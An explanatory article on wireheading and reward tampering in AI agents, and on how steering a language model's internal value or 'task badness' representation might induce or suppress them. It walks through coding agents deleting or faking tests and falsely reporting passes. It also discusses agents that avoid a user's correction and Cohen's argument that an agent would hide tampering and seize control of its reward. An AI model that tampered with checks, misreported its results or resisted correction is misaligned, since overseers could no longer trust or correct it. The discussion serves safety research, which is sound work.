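# Steering a Model's Internal Reward Expectation: Can It Induce or Suppress Wireheading?

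## Wireheading, expected reward and steering explained

Wireheading is getting a signal of success without achieving the success it is meant to indicate. The term comes from experiments with electrodes in rats' brains, and AI researchers now also use it for systems that get a high score by interfering with the scoring. Several research groups have found patterns in language models' internal activity that appear to track how well a task is going, and they can strengthen or weaken those patterns while the model works. If a model has an internal estimate of its own success, someone can therefore raise or lower that estimate without changing how well the model is actually doing.

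Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad*, note that people often cheat when a task is going badly, and they look for a comparable state in language models that cheat on programming tasks. If an internal representation of failure makes a model more likely to cheat, weakening that representation might keep the model honest. The same change might also do harm, because a model that represents every attempt as a success has no reason to check its work.

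### From the rat's lever to the reward signal

James Olds, a psychologist newly arrived at McGill University, discovered by accident that a rat would seek out electrical stimulation of its brain. He was trying to stimulate a part of the midbrain that governs sleep, but in one rat the electrode missed. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, describes how Olds gave the rat brief shocks by pressing a button and noticed that it kept returning to where it had received the last one. Soon he could lead it to almost any spot in the box by giving it a shock for each step in the right direction. He then kept the rat without food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze with mash at the end of both arms. Olds gave the shock halfway down the right arm, and the rat stopped there and never reached the food.

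In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954), Olds and Milner let rats press a lever to send electric current into their own brains. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, a summary of the experiment, each press delivered current during a three-hour period and did nothing during a half-hour one, and the experimenters compared how much of each period the rat spent pressing. Olds reported in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (1958) that a rat used to the box pressed about five times an hour or less without current. With current, it pressed 200 times an hour or more, and up to 7,000 at the most effective sites. One animal kept up more than 2,000 presses an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. Rats with electrodes further forward in the brain slowed down over a long session, so later retellings that describe the rats as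 insatiable leave out part of the results.

What the current did for the animal is also less clear than the retellings suggest. *Seeking motivation and reward*, a review of later work, reports that the same stimulation makes animals run about, sniff, and work harder for other rewards. This looks more like a drive to search than the enjoyment of having found something, although researchers first interpreted the effect as pleasure. It is similarly unclear how a pattern that researchers label "going well" affects a language model. It might affect the model as though the job were done, or it might simply keep the model going.

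The name "wireheading" comes from Larry Niven's science fiction stories, beginning with a 1969 novella, in which "wireheads" feed current into the pleasure centres of their brains and neglect everything else. AI theorists then took up the idea, and *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) connects the rats with the "delusion box", an imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its own observations.

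### Hacking, tampering and false success

Suppose a company uses a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, to repair a function that sorts invoices by date. Twenty automatic tests check the repair. The agent scores 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

The agent might write a lookup table that holds the twenty answers the tests check for. The function then passes every test but fails on the twenty-first invoice. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well by a route the designers did not intend. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) notes that it has been a recognised safety problem in practice for about a decade. The tests here work as written, but they check too little.

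The agent might instead open the test file and delete the check that keeps failing. This is reward tampering, because the agent has altered the process that produces the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) defines tampering as improper influence on the reward process, which excludes merely gaming a reward function. The definition includes interference with the information that goes into the process, so an agent that left the tests alone but pointed them at somebody else's working copy of the function would also be tampering.

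The closest match to the rat is an agent that replaces the program that runs the tests with one that prints "20 passed" whatever the code does, so the score no longer depends on the task. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents this as a "self-delusion function" that returns the same reward for any input. This is wireheading in the classic sense, but authors define the term differently. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, apply it to any manipulation of the measurement, including the deleted test, and treat wireheading as a subset of reward hacking. They separate the two because the remedies differ. Better tests can stop an agent from passing with a lookup table, but preventing tampering requires tests that the agent cannot reach.

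Experiments often group these acts under one label, so it helps to check what the experimenters counted. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues use the terms "hacks" and "cheats" throughout. On ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass, they count a hack when the model changes the tests, which is tampering. In another of their settings, the model can call a forbidden function that returns the right answer. Calling it is reward hacking but not tampering, because the measure stays intact.

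A language model can also get the signal of success without changing any files. The agent runs the twenty tests, the output lists a failure, and the agent writes that everything passed and closes the task. This is false success, which means behaving as though the task were done when it is not. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues saw it in a model they had steered strongly away from the "going badly" state. The model wrote that a test had passed immediately after a tool reported that it had failed. A deliberate lie would look much the same from outside, so telling the two apart requires evidence from the model's written reasoning or internal activity.

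"Wireheading-like behaviour" means either tampering or false success, and an experiment has to count them separately. An agent may tamper with the tests because it recognises that its code is broken. In a case of false success, the agent leaves the tests unchanged but mishandles the result. An intervention that stops tampering could therefore cause false success.

### Value and prediction error

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error, has precise terms for an expectation of success and for surprise at the outcome. Reward is the number that scores the agent's behaviour. The value of a state *s* is the total reward the agent can expect from there onward:

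V(s) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … | s ]

Here r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards still to come, E is the average over possible outcomes, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The invoice task gives a single reward at the end, 1 for success or 0 for failure. With γ set to 1, the value of any moment in the task is the chance of success from that moment.

The prediction error, also called the temporal-difference or TD error, compares what the agent expected with what it now has:

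δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where s′ is the state that follows s, and r is the reward received on the way. Say the agent begins with a 0.5 chance of repairing the function. It finds the bug in the code that reads dates, and its chance rises to 0.8. No reward has arrived yet, so the error is 0 + 0.8 − 0.5 = +0.3. Then the final test run fails and the task is over. The reward is 0, nothing more can follow, and the error is 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −0.8. Had the run passed, the error would have been only +0.2, since most of the good news was already in the estimate.

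The two quantities can easily differ. An agent that is doing well, exactly as expected, has a high value and an error of zero, while one whose poor position has just improved slightly has a low value and a positive error.

Agents that choose between actions need a finer quantity, Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, set out the standard learning rule, in which the prediction error corrects the estimate:

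Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ηδ

The learning rate η sets the fraction of the error that is added to the estimate. If η is 0.1, an error of +0.3 raises an estimate of 0.5 to 0.53. The current estimate influences what the agent does now, and the error then changes the estimate it will use next time.

### What a finished model can expect

In training, reward works by changing the model. Africa and Ting describe a typical loop. The model writes an answer. The training program scores it, subtracts a running average of earlier scores, and uses the result to adjust the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how it turns input into output. The running average is a crude expectation of reward, but it is stored in the training program, outside the model.

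A deployed language model ordinarily has fixed weights and receives no training reward. If a user types "+1", this only adds text to the model's context. "Reward expectation" in such a model must therefore mean something the model computes from that context. *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) defines value as the likelihood that the model's ongoing strategy will achieve its goals, which fits this case. A long coding session contains plenty of evidence about that likelihood, such as error messages and the model's own remarks.

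Language models can also do something like learning within the context. Demircan and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B play a small game in which it chose left or right and the prompt recorded the points. Its choices improved over the rounds although its weights stayed the same. Experiments on the internal activity of language models are needed to test whether they compute value and prediction error when they do this.

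### How steering works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes along the way are called activations. Each token has a vector called the residual stream, and each layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it. In Llama 3 70B, the vector has 8,192 entries.

To build a steering vector, researchers collect two sets of texts that differ in one respect, run the model on both, and subtract the averages:

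v = (mean activation on set A) − (mean activation on set B)

Subtracting the means tends to cancel whatever the two sets share. For example, if the means were (2.0, 5.0) and (0.5, 5.0), the vector would be (1.5, 0).

What a steering vector represents depends on how the texts used to compute it differ. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues had each model write short stories about 50 tasks, from merging code to tuning a piano, once with the task going well and once with it going badly. They forbade the model to name emotions or state how the task was going, and they included no examples of cheating. Their vector, which they call task badness, is the average for the bad stories minus the average for the good ones.

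Jiang and colleagues compared a model's activations at different points in the same passage. They generated 300 conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, and a user answers +1 or −1. In one example, the rule is to include a dash. After working this out, the player writes "I just ate a sandwich – and I absolutely loved it." They subtracted the activations on the words before the dash, where the goal has not yet been met, from those on the words after it, where it has. They averaged such differences over all the conversations to get the value axis.

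To apply the vector, researchers add it to the residual stream at a chosen layer while the model runs:

h becomes h + αv

Here h is the activation vector at one token and α is the dose. Researchers usually state the dose as a fraction of the residual stream's typical length at that layer, so if that length is 100, a dose of 0.25 adds a vector of length 25. A negative α subtracts the vector. Task badness points towards failure, so the experimenter subtracts it to make the model represent its situation as better. The later layers process the altered activations as though the text had produced them. Steering does not change the weights, the files or the test results.

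Researchers infer a vector's label from the texts used to build it. If the bad stories were also longer or gloomier in style, the vector would partly reflect those differences too. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their axis may contain such artifacts of how it was built. Researchers commonly also steer with a random vector of the same magnitude to see how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all.

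In these experiments the researcher controls the signal, as Olds controlled the brain stimulation of his first rat. The experiments can show how raising the signal affects a model, but not whether the model would raise it itself.

### Three things to change

"Raising a model's reward expectation" can mean at least three interventions, which have different effects in a textbook agent. In the invoice task, after several failed attempts, the agent rates another honest repair at 0.3 and deleting the still-failing test at 0.2, perhaps because a reviewer might notice the deletion.

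One intervention raises the agent's estimate of the present state's value, say by adding 0.4 to the estimates for both options. The honest repair still leads, 0.7 to 0.6, so the choice between the two does not change, but the agent may become more or less ready to give up.

Changing the value attached to one option directly affects the choice. If only the estimate for deleting the test rises, from 0.2 to 0.5, the agent tampers. Jiang and colleagues found signs of this separation in Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. When they steered along the value axis on the words that named one option in a user's list, the model did not pick that option more often. It did when they steered with a second vector, built from a different contrast in the same conversations.

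The remaining target is the prediction error. Suppose the agent's estimate of success is 0.7, the tests fail, and the estimate should drop to 0.3, an error of −0.4. If an experimenter holds the error at zero, the estimate stays at 0.7 and the agent learns nothing from the failure. Raising the estimate beforehand instead makes the error from the same failure larger. If the agent had started at 0.9 and still dropped to 0.3, the error would have been −0.6.

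Demircan and colleagues intervened on the prediction error using a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of means. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few separate features. In Llama, they found a feature whose strength rose and fell with the prediction error. When they set that feature to zero, the model did significantly worse at the game.

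## The view that agents pursue expected reward

The effect of steering should depend on how the agent uses its value estimates. Much of the theory of wireheading assumes that the agent estimates how much reward each available action would bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. This procedure does not distinguish between reward earned by doing the task and reward obtained by interfering with the scoring, so the agent tampers whenever it expects tampering to bring more reward. Theorists who hold this view add that a more capable agent will find more ways to gain reward by tampering.

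### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step, the agent acts on the world and also writes a program for the box. The world produces an observation, the box runs the program on it, and the agent receives the output. The initial program passes every observation through unchanged.

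The reward is part of the observation, as a number between 0 and 1, so the agent can write a program that always replaces it with 1. It may be wrong about the box, though, and then it loses the reward it could have earned honestly. Let P be the agent's confidence that the box exists, and r̄ the reward it expects if the box exists but it behaves honestly. Using the box brings at least P × 1. Honest behaviour brings at most P × r̄ + (1 − P), on the generous assumption that a world without a box pays the full reward of 1. The first quantity exceeds the second when

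P > 1 / (2 − r̄)

An agent that expects nothing from honest work will therefore use the box once it is more than 50% sure that the box exists. If it expects 0.5, it needs to be 67% sure, and if it expects 0.9, it needs to be 91% sure. These are upper limits, and the agent may switch when it is less sure. Expecting a high reward from honest work can delay wireheading, but an agent that is certain the box exists will use it whenever honest work would bring less than the maximum.

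Ring and Orseau applied the same reasoning to other designs. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations uses the box to produce those observations, and an agent that seeks to predict its inputs uses the box to make them predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because it learns nothing about the world from inputs it has written itself.

The reward-maximiser can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of the observation intact, so it can still see what is happening around it. This matters if something in the world can rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the agent either keeps its original program or becomes a "simpleton" that always takes the same action. They argue that the reward-maximiser's best policy in this case is the same as that of an agent whose only aim is to survive. A planning agent with its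 reward fixed at the maximum would therefore have a reason to keep it there.

### Observed reward and true reward

Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter put the problem into a one-step model in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*. In their example, a judge watches a chess game and issues an inner reward, ř, of 1 if the agent wins and −1 if it loses. The agent receives only an observed reward:

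r = d(ř)

Here d is the self-delusion function, which depends on the state of the agent's sensors. Normally it returns the inner reward unchanged. If the agent has altered its sensors to report a win, d returns 1 for every inner reward, including the −1 for a lost game.

The agent chooses the action a with the highest expected observed reward:

V(a) = Σ B(s | a) B(r | s) r

B(s | a) is the agent's probability that action a leads to state s, B(r | s) is its probability of then observing reward r, and the sum runs over all states and rewards. The formula does not include the inner reward. If the agent gives itself a 70% chance of winning honestly, the expected reward of playing honestly is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If altering the sensors would work 90% of the time, and the agent would lose otherwise, the expected reward of altering them is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the agent alters the sensors.

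An agent could instead maximise a utility function u(s), which scores the state of the world directly. In a board game, a false report of a win does not change the position, so this agent gains nothing from altering its sensors. Everitt and Hutter compare the two designs using the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives its user pleasant delusions but leaves them no longer useful in the real world. The reward-maximiser would enter the machine and the utility-maximiser would not. However, somebody has to write the utility function, which is hard for a task such as making people happy.

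Everitt and Hutter also ran a small simulation with 20 states, one for each combination of five situations and four settings of the self-delusion function. One setting always returned the highest reward, 3, and the reward-maximiser always chose a state with that setting.

A simulation in *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) shows more clearly how an agent's expectations affect its behaviour. The agent searched a maze for a tile that dispensed rewards. Another tile let it alter its sensors so that every later reward was the largest whole number the software could safely handle, about 10¹⁶. The agent searched normally until this second tile came within its planning horizon of six steps, then abandoned the search and went straight to it. After that, every action brought the same reward and the agent did nothing useful. The second tile was there from the start, but the agent only responded to it once its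 plans included the reward it would bring.

These simulations show what follows if an agent maximises observed reward. The experimenters wrote that objective into the software, so the results are not evidence that training produces such an agent.

### Rocks and diamonds

In the chess model, the agent corrupts the reward on its way from the judge. Everitt and colleagues examine an agent that can change the rule for calculating reward. Their example is a grid in which the agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Two settings, each either +1 or −1, determine the reward:

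R = (diamond setting × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock setting × rocks in the goal area)

The designers want diamonds to count +1 and rocks −1, but at the start the settings wrongly reward rocks. When the agent visits a tile that represents the user, the user corrects both settings. The agent can also flip each setting by stepping on another tile. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the reward is 1 − 2 = −1 under the correct settings and 3 if both settings are +1. A standard reinforcement learning agent therefore does best by setting both to +1 and collecting both rocks and diamonds.

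Everitt and colleagues analyse the example with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show which quantities can affect others. One path runs from the agent's action through the position of the objects to the reward, and another runs from the action through the settings to the reward. The designers want the agent to use only the path through the objects, because the user benefits from the objects being in the right places and gains nothing from a change in the settings. However, a standard agent will use any path that raises its total reward.

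An arrow shows only that an influence is possible. The influence may be weak, or the agent may not know about it. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent may have a reason to tamper. They also note that the agent has nothing to gain by changing a reward function that already gives the maximum in every state. Similarly, the delusion-box formula implies that an agent gains nothing from the box if it expects the full reward from honest work.

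### An agent that investigates its own reward

The argument becomes more worrying if a capable agent would look for a way to tamper, and Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that it would. Designers give an agent a large reward to signal that something about the world is satisfactory, and the agent has to work out what. It may conclude that they were satisfied by the reward being sent, and no observation can refute this.

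Their main example removes the difficulty of measuring what people want. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. Its reward may equal the number on the box (which Michael Cohen calls the distal model) or the number the camera reads (the proximal model).

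The agent can test these models by putting a piece of paper with another number between the box and the camera. The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* explains that the reward then matches the number on the paper, so the agent rejects the distal model and tries to maximise the number the camera sees. The agent can always make that number slightly more secure by using more energy to protect the camera from asteroids or people. The article concludes that humans would probably not survive the deployment of a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind.

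Cohen sets out six assumptions behind this conclusion in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands when information is worth its cost.
3. It does not begin with an overwhelming bias towards the distal model.
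4. Experiments to decide between the models cost it little.
5. It has enough possible actions that some plan would give it lasting control of its reward.
6. It can beat less capable opponents in any contest that it is possible to win.

The argument needs all six assumptions, and Cohen gives cases in which some of them fail. For a chess program, the theory that it gets reward for winning is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that evaluates the game, so the program would have no reason to test the more complicated one. An agent that maximizes only its next few rewards would give up too much reward by experimenting. Cohen has also designed an agent that does not plan in the way the second assumption requires.

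One obvious remedy is to show the agent the piece of paper during training and press a button that means "this reward does not count". Cohen replies that the agent could then adopt a slightly longer proximal model, in which reward equals what the camera records unless somebody has pressed the button. Enough such examples might make the proximal model so complicated that the agent never considers it, and Cohen would like researchers to investigate whether this could work.

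The interviewers also ask why the agent would take over the world when it could edit its own memory. Cohen answers that people would notice and shut it down, which would be a poor result for an agent pursuing long-term reward. An agent that expected to be caught would not tamper with its reward until it could keep control. This makes the argument hard to test on weaker systems, because an agent that was waiting would behave much like one that did not pursue reward.

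Cohen and other researchers repeated the warning in *Science* in 2024. The blog post *Existential risks from AI?* (2024) quotes them describing a reinforcement learning agent as one that "aims to select actions that it expects will lead to higher rewards". The AI safety researchers Alex Turner and Steven Byrnes dispute that training necessarily produces an agent with that aim.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

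If an agent does have that aim, designers can change which reward it aims for. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an agent should judge all the futures it imagines by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. A standard agent at time k adds up the rewards that it expects to receive at later times t:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Sₜ is the state at time t, and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent maximises

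Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

where Θₖ is the reward function in force when it makes the decision. In the invoice example, a standard coding agent that considers deleting the failing test predicts that the remaining nineteen will pass, and gives the plan a high value. The modified agent asks how the resulting code would do on the original twenty tests. It would still fail one, so deleting the test brings no benefit.

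*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) draws the same distinction, and calls agents "hedonistic" if they judge the future by the utility function they will have then. According to *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent that judges changes by its present utility function will not choose to rewrite that function, and so will not delude itself in that way.

This creates a new problem if the present reward function is wrong. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the initial settings reward rocks. An agent that predicts how a correction would change its later behaviour will avoid the user, because a future spent gathering diamonds scores poorly under its present reward function. It will also leave the settings alone and keep gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues propose instead an agent that plans as though its present reward function would govern all its later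 actions, even though the user may change it. This agent has no reason to avoid the user or to seek a correction. In the example, it accepts the correction and gathers diamonds as intended.

Even this version assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could inspect the function, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that the agent would cooperate. This version also assumes that the reward depends on the state of the world and not on the function's later settings.

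The remedy leaves the inputs to the reward function unprotected. In another version of the grid, the agent can add fake diamonds to what it sees, like small pictures taped to a camera lens, and a reward function that counts visible diamonds will include them. The coding agent's present reward function would also give a high reward if the agent pointed the tests at somebody else's working copy. Everitt and colleagues suggest basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world rather than what it observes, which requires a reward function that interprets those beliefs correctly.

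The remedy also doesn't help if the reward function is a poor measure of the task, as with the lookup table that passes every test. Another, practical obstacle is that the agent has to predict future states and apply an explicit reward function to them. Everitt and colleagues leave turning their designs into practical, scalable algorithms to future work.

### What steering should do to such an agent

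Steering value changes the result of these calculations directly. Suppose the coding agent estimates the value of continuing an honest repair at 0.6, deleting the failing test at 0.5, and handing the task back unfinished for a small fixed reward at 0.2. If it always takes the option with the highest value, it will continue the repair.

Many agents choose with some randomness, using a softmax, a formula that gives options with higher values a greater probability:

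P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

The sum covers every option b, and the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. The table shows the effects of several interventions with τ set to 0.1.

| Change to the estimates | Values: repair, tamper, quit | Probability: repair, tamper, quit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 | 72%, 27%, 1% |
| Add 0.3 to all three | 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 | 72%, 27%, 1% |
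| Add 0.2 to tampering | 0.6, 0.7, 0.2 | 27%, 73%, under 1% |
| Add 0.2 to repair | 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 | 95%, 5%, under 1% |
| Subtract 0.5 from repair and tampering | 0.1, 0.0, 0.2 | 24%, 9%, 67% |

Adding 0.3 to every option's expected reward leaves the order of the options unchanged. It doesn't change the softmax probabilities either, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator by exp(0.3/τ), which cancels.

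Adding 0.2 to the expected reward for tampering alone reverses the choice, though a softmax agent still picks the repair 27% of the time. Adding the same amount to the repair instead makes tampering rare. This resembles the effect of r̄ in the delusion-box formula, where a higher expectation of honest reward makes the agent slower to use the box.

In the last row, the agent expects less reward from continuing, but its reward for handing the task back is fixed. An agent that takes the highest-valued action quits, and one that uses the softmax quits about two-thirds of the time. Raising both values for continuing would make the agent more persistent. The effect of steering the present state's value therefore depends on whether it also changes the value of leaving. If steering changes all three values equally, persistence stays the same.

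These results hold only if the additions are equal and the agent can represent the new values. If the highest value it can represent is 1, adding 0.5 to all three options brings both repair and tampering to 1. The agent can then no longer tell which is better, so a strong uniform increase could make tampering more likely. The amount that must be added to tampering alone to put it ahead of repair depends on the gap between the two. Here, anything above 0.1 is enough, but in Aslanides's maze the gap was about 10¹⁶.

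Steering the prediction error would take longer to affect the choice. Suppose the agent sometimes tampers, and each time the experimenter sets the resulting error to +0.4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for tampering rises by 0.04 each time. It starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.62 after the third time, when it first exceeds the estimate of 0.6 for the repair.

The current-reward-function remedy would not protect an agent from this kind of intervention. It lowers the value the agent calculates for deleting a test, but an experimenter can raise that value afterward.

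If a language model chooses in this way, steering the value of one option should strongly affect what it does. Steering the value of its present state should affect how long it persists, provided the value of quitting stays fixed, and shifting all values equally should have no effect. Experimenters who test this need to count quitting separately from tampering. In the last row of the table, tampering falls from 27% to 9% because the agent quits more often. When it does not quit, it still tampers 27% of the time, so the fall is not evidence of greater honesty.

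## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its goal

The calculations above assume that an agent compares its options by the reward it expects from each. In 2022, Alex Turner argued that training with reward does not usually produce such an agent. In his view, reward strengthens whatever computations came before it, and the trained agent need not pursue reward or even represent it. Raising an agent's estimate of its reward might then not change its choices, because it may not use that estimate to make them.

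### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's argument mainly concerns policy-gradient methods, which directly adjust the policy, the part of an agent that turns a situation into an action. In their simplest form, they change the policy's weights w after each action:

w ← w + η(r − b)∇log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives action a in state s, and ∇log π(a | s) is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The baseline b can be the running average that Africa and Ting's training program keeps outside the model. Suppose the coding agent repairs the invoice function and scores 1 when the average is 0.4. The difference is +0.6, so training makes the steps that led to the repair more likely.

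Turner imagines a robot that puts rubbish in a bin while a person presses a button to reward it. The robot's computations at those moments are about rubbish and bins, so the reward strengthens tendencies such as picking up rubbish when it comes into view. If the robot later works out that the button causes the reward, this gives it no reason to press the button. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press again, but the robot has no existing tendency to act for the sake of being reinforced.

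Textbook theorems guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the behaviour that earns the most reward, but Turner argues that these theorems require far more exploration than a real agent can do. If the theorems applied to people, he says, anyone would eventually cross the world to take cocaine, however little it interested them at first. A robot that pressed the button by accident early in training might well learn to keep pressing it, so Turner advises keeping the button out of reach until the robot understands its effects. He expects the robot to refuse to press it after that, because the robot can foresee that pressing would make it stop putting rubbish away.

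Training favours agents that get reward, but it doesn't necessarily favour agents that want it, because it selects just as strongly for pursuing anything that accompanies reward. If the agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects equally for reaching red objects. Turner also points out that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim to do so.

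An agent can still learn to cheat without having reward as its goal. If the coding agent happens to pass the tests with a lookup table, the reward strengthens the steps that produced the table. The agent may then cheat again from habit, without estimating how much reward cheating would bring, in which case lowering the reward it expects would not stop it.

### Agents that know about their training

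Turner's original account fits language models less well than it fits the robot. Language models learn about reward from ordinary text before reinforcement learning begins, so a model may already think about its score while it works, and training can strengthen those thoughts. Turner now accepts this and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022. He adds that models may have learned a stereotype that clever AIs seek reward, and may act it out.

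*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that training results alone cannot settle the matter because agents with very different motivations can all behave in ways that reinforcement learning favours. One coding agent might repair the invoice function because it wants working code, another from habit and a third to get the score. If all three write the same code, they get the same reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them.

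Varied training might still favour an agent that seeks the score, because checking how a program reads dates helps with only a few tasks, while working out what the scorer rewards helps with nearly all of them. A comment on *Physics of RL toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward* makes this argument, on the condition that improvements on one task carry over to others. It also suggests that explicit reasoning about reward might help an agent discover better strategies. Turner had anticipated part of this argument, and replied that varied training selects just as strongly for agents that do the rewarded activities without seeking the score.

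An agent that models its training could also develop an aim that is close to reward but distinct from it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes one such agent, which wants to be the version its developers deploy and would give up reward to achieve this. Steering its expected reward might therefore have little effect, while changing its estimate of being deployed could have a large one. In his report *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith warns that agents that do seek reward within a training episode would plausibly try to seize control of that reward. An agent's aim may also change after training, and *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motivations.

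Some critics think Turner draws his general conclusion from too narrow a class of algorithms. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner agrees that AIXI, a theoretical agent that plans to maximise reward, would pursue it. He suspects that whether an agent pursues reward depends mainly on how much of its computation goes into searching through possible futures while it acts.

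Reward hacking by language models does not settle the dispute either. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner distinguishes between finding an unintended way to satisfy a specification, as the lookup table does, and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led Claude towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in far fewer than 1% of about 33,000 trials. This is evidence against a strong general urge to tamper, but a model could also hold back because it expects to be caught or because earlier training discouraged editing such files. A commenter on the post doubted that Turner's distinction was natural.

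A model's written reasoning is also ambiguous, because "to get higher reward" may be shorthand for doing the task well. A better test would have the coding agent choose between a working repair that the scorer will wrongly record as 0 and a broken one that it will record as 1. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. He predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a system that both shows this preference more than 70% of the time across varied tasks and tries to influence the reward signal.

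### Plans and learned desires

Steven Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion about agents that do plan. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, he considers a possible AI that learns roughly the way he thinks the brain does, by building a model of the world and using it to choose between plans. He describes it as an agent with desires and a "little demon" that edits them. The agent chooses the plan it finds most desirable. When the reward arrives, the demon compares it with how desirable the agent found the result, and adjusts the desires to reduce the difference. For example, if the agent gave an outcome 10 points of desire and the reward was −5, the demon makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable.

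In reinforcement learning terms, the desires are a learned value function and the demon is the rule that updates it. The agent cannot query the reward function about a future it only imagines, so it has to evaluate that future with the value function it has learned so far, which may be wrong.

Byrnes gives the example of cocaine, which he has never taken. He believes it would give him intense feelings, but he is almost indifferent to the idea of taking it. Reading about the drug has hardly changed his learned values, though taking it would change them strongly. Similarly, an agent could correctly predict that tampering would bring a large reward and still not want to do it.

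The agent might also come to want the reward itself. Byrnes defines a weak drive to wirehead as "I want a higher reward, other things equal." With a strong drive, reward is "the sum total of everything that I care about in the universe". He later described the strong drive as a willingness to do anything to get a higher reward signal. He expects agents of this kind to have the weak drive by default, because the update will sometimes reinforce the thought of reward. It will also reinforce thoughts of food or friends, and once the agent values any of these, reward is no longer the only thing it cares about.

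Thoughts of reward may receive little of the credit anyway. A child learns early that eating sweets predicts a reward, and much later that certain brain signals predict it equally well. By then the child already expects the reward from the sweets, so no prediction error remains to make the brain signals desirable. Psychologists call this blocking. The credit may also go mainly to whatever the agent was thinking about just before the prediction error.

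Even a weak drive could be dangerous because, as Cohen argued, the agent may first take control from anyone who would stop it. Byrnes also sees a dilemma for designers. The value function has to learn enough from reward to give the agent useful goals, but if it matched the reward function perfectly, including in cases of tampering, the agent would wirehead.

Steering value should have a large and immediate effect on Byrnes's agent, because the agent uses its learned values to choose between plans. For safety, he proposes giving the agent separate value estimates for drives such as curiosity and following norms, so that operators could immediately redirect its long-term plans by changing the weight of each drive. Raising the overall signal would be less useful, because the agent relies on that signal to decide which thoughts to pursue. Byrnes expects planning to become impossible if the signal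 stays stuck at a very positive level.

### When the policy ignores the estimate

Other agents have a value estimate that plays no part in their choices. In actor-critic training, the actor is the policy and the critic is a separate estimator of value. The prediction error, δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s), updates both of them:

V(s) ← V(s) + ηδ

w ← w + ηδ∇log π(a | s)

The critic helps training by estimating how good a result to expect, so that the actual result can be compared with it. The actor chooses according to π(a | s), which does not contain the critic's value estimate, V. Developers can therefore delete the critic after training without changing the actor's behavior. Raising the critic's estimate for a half-finished repair from 0.5 to 0.9 then would not change the actor's next step either.

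During training, the same change alters the errors. If the next action ends the task, the error falls from +0.5 to +0.1 after a success and from −0.5 to −0.9 after a failure. If every available action ends the task, the change lowers the error by 0.4 whichever action the actor takes, so the effects on the policy cancel out on average.

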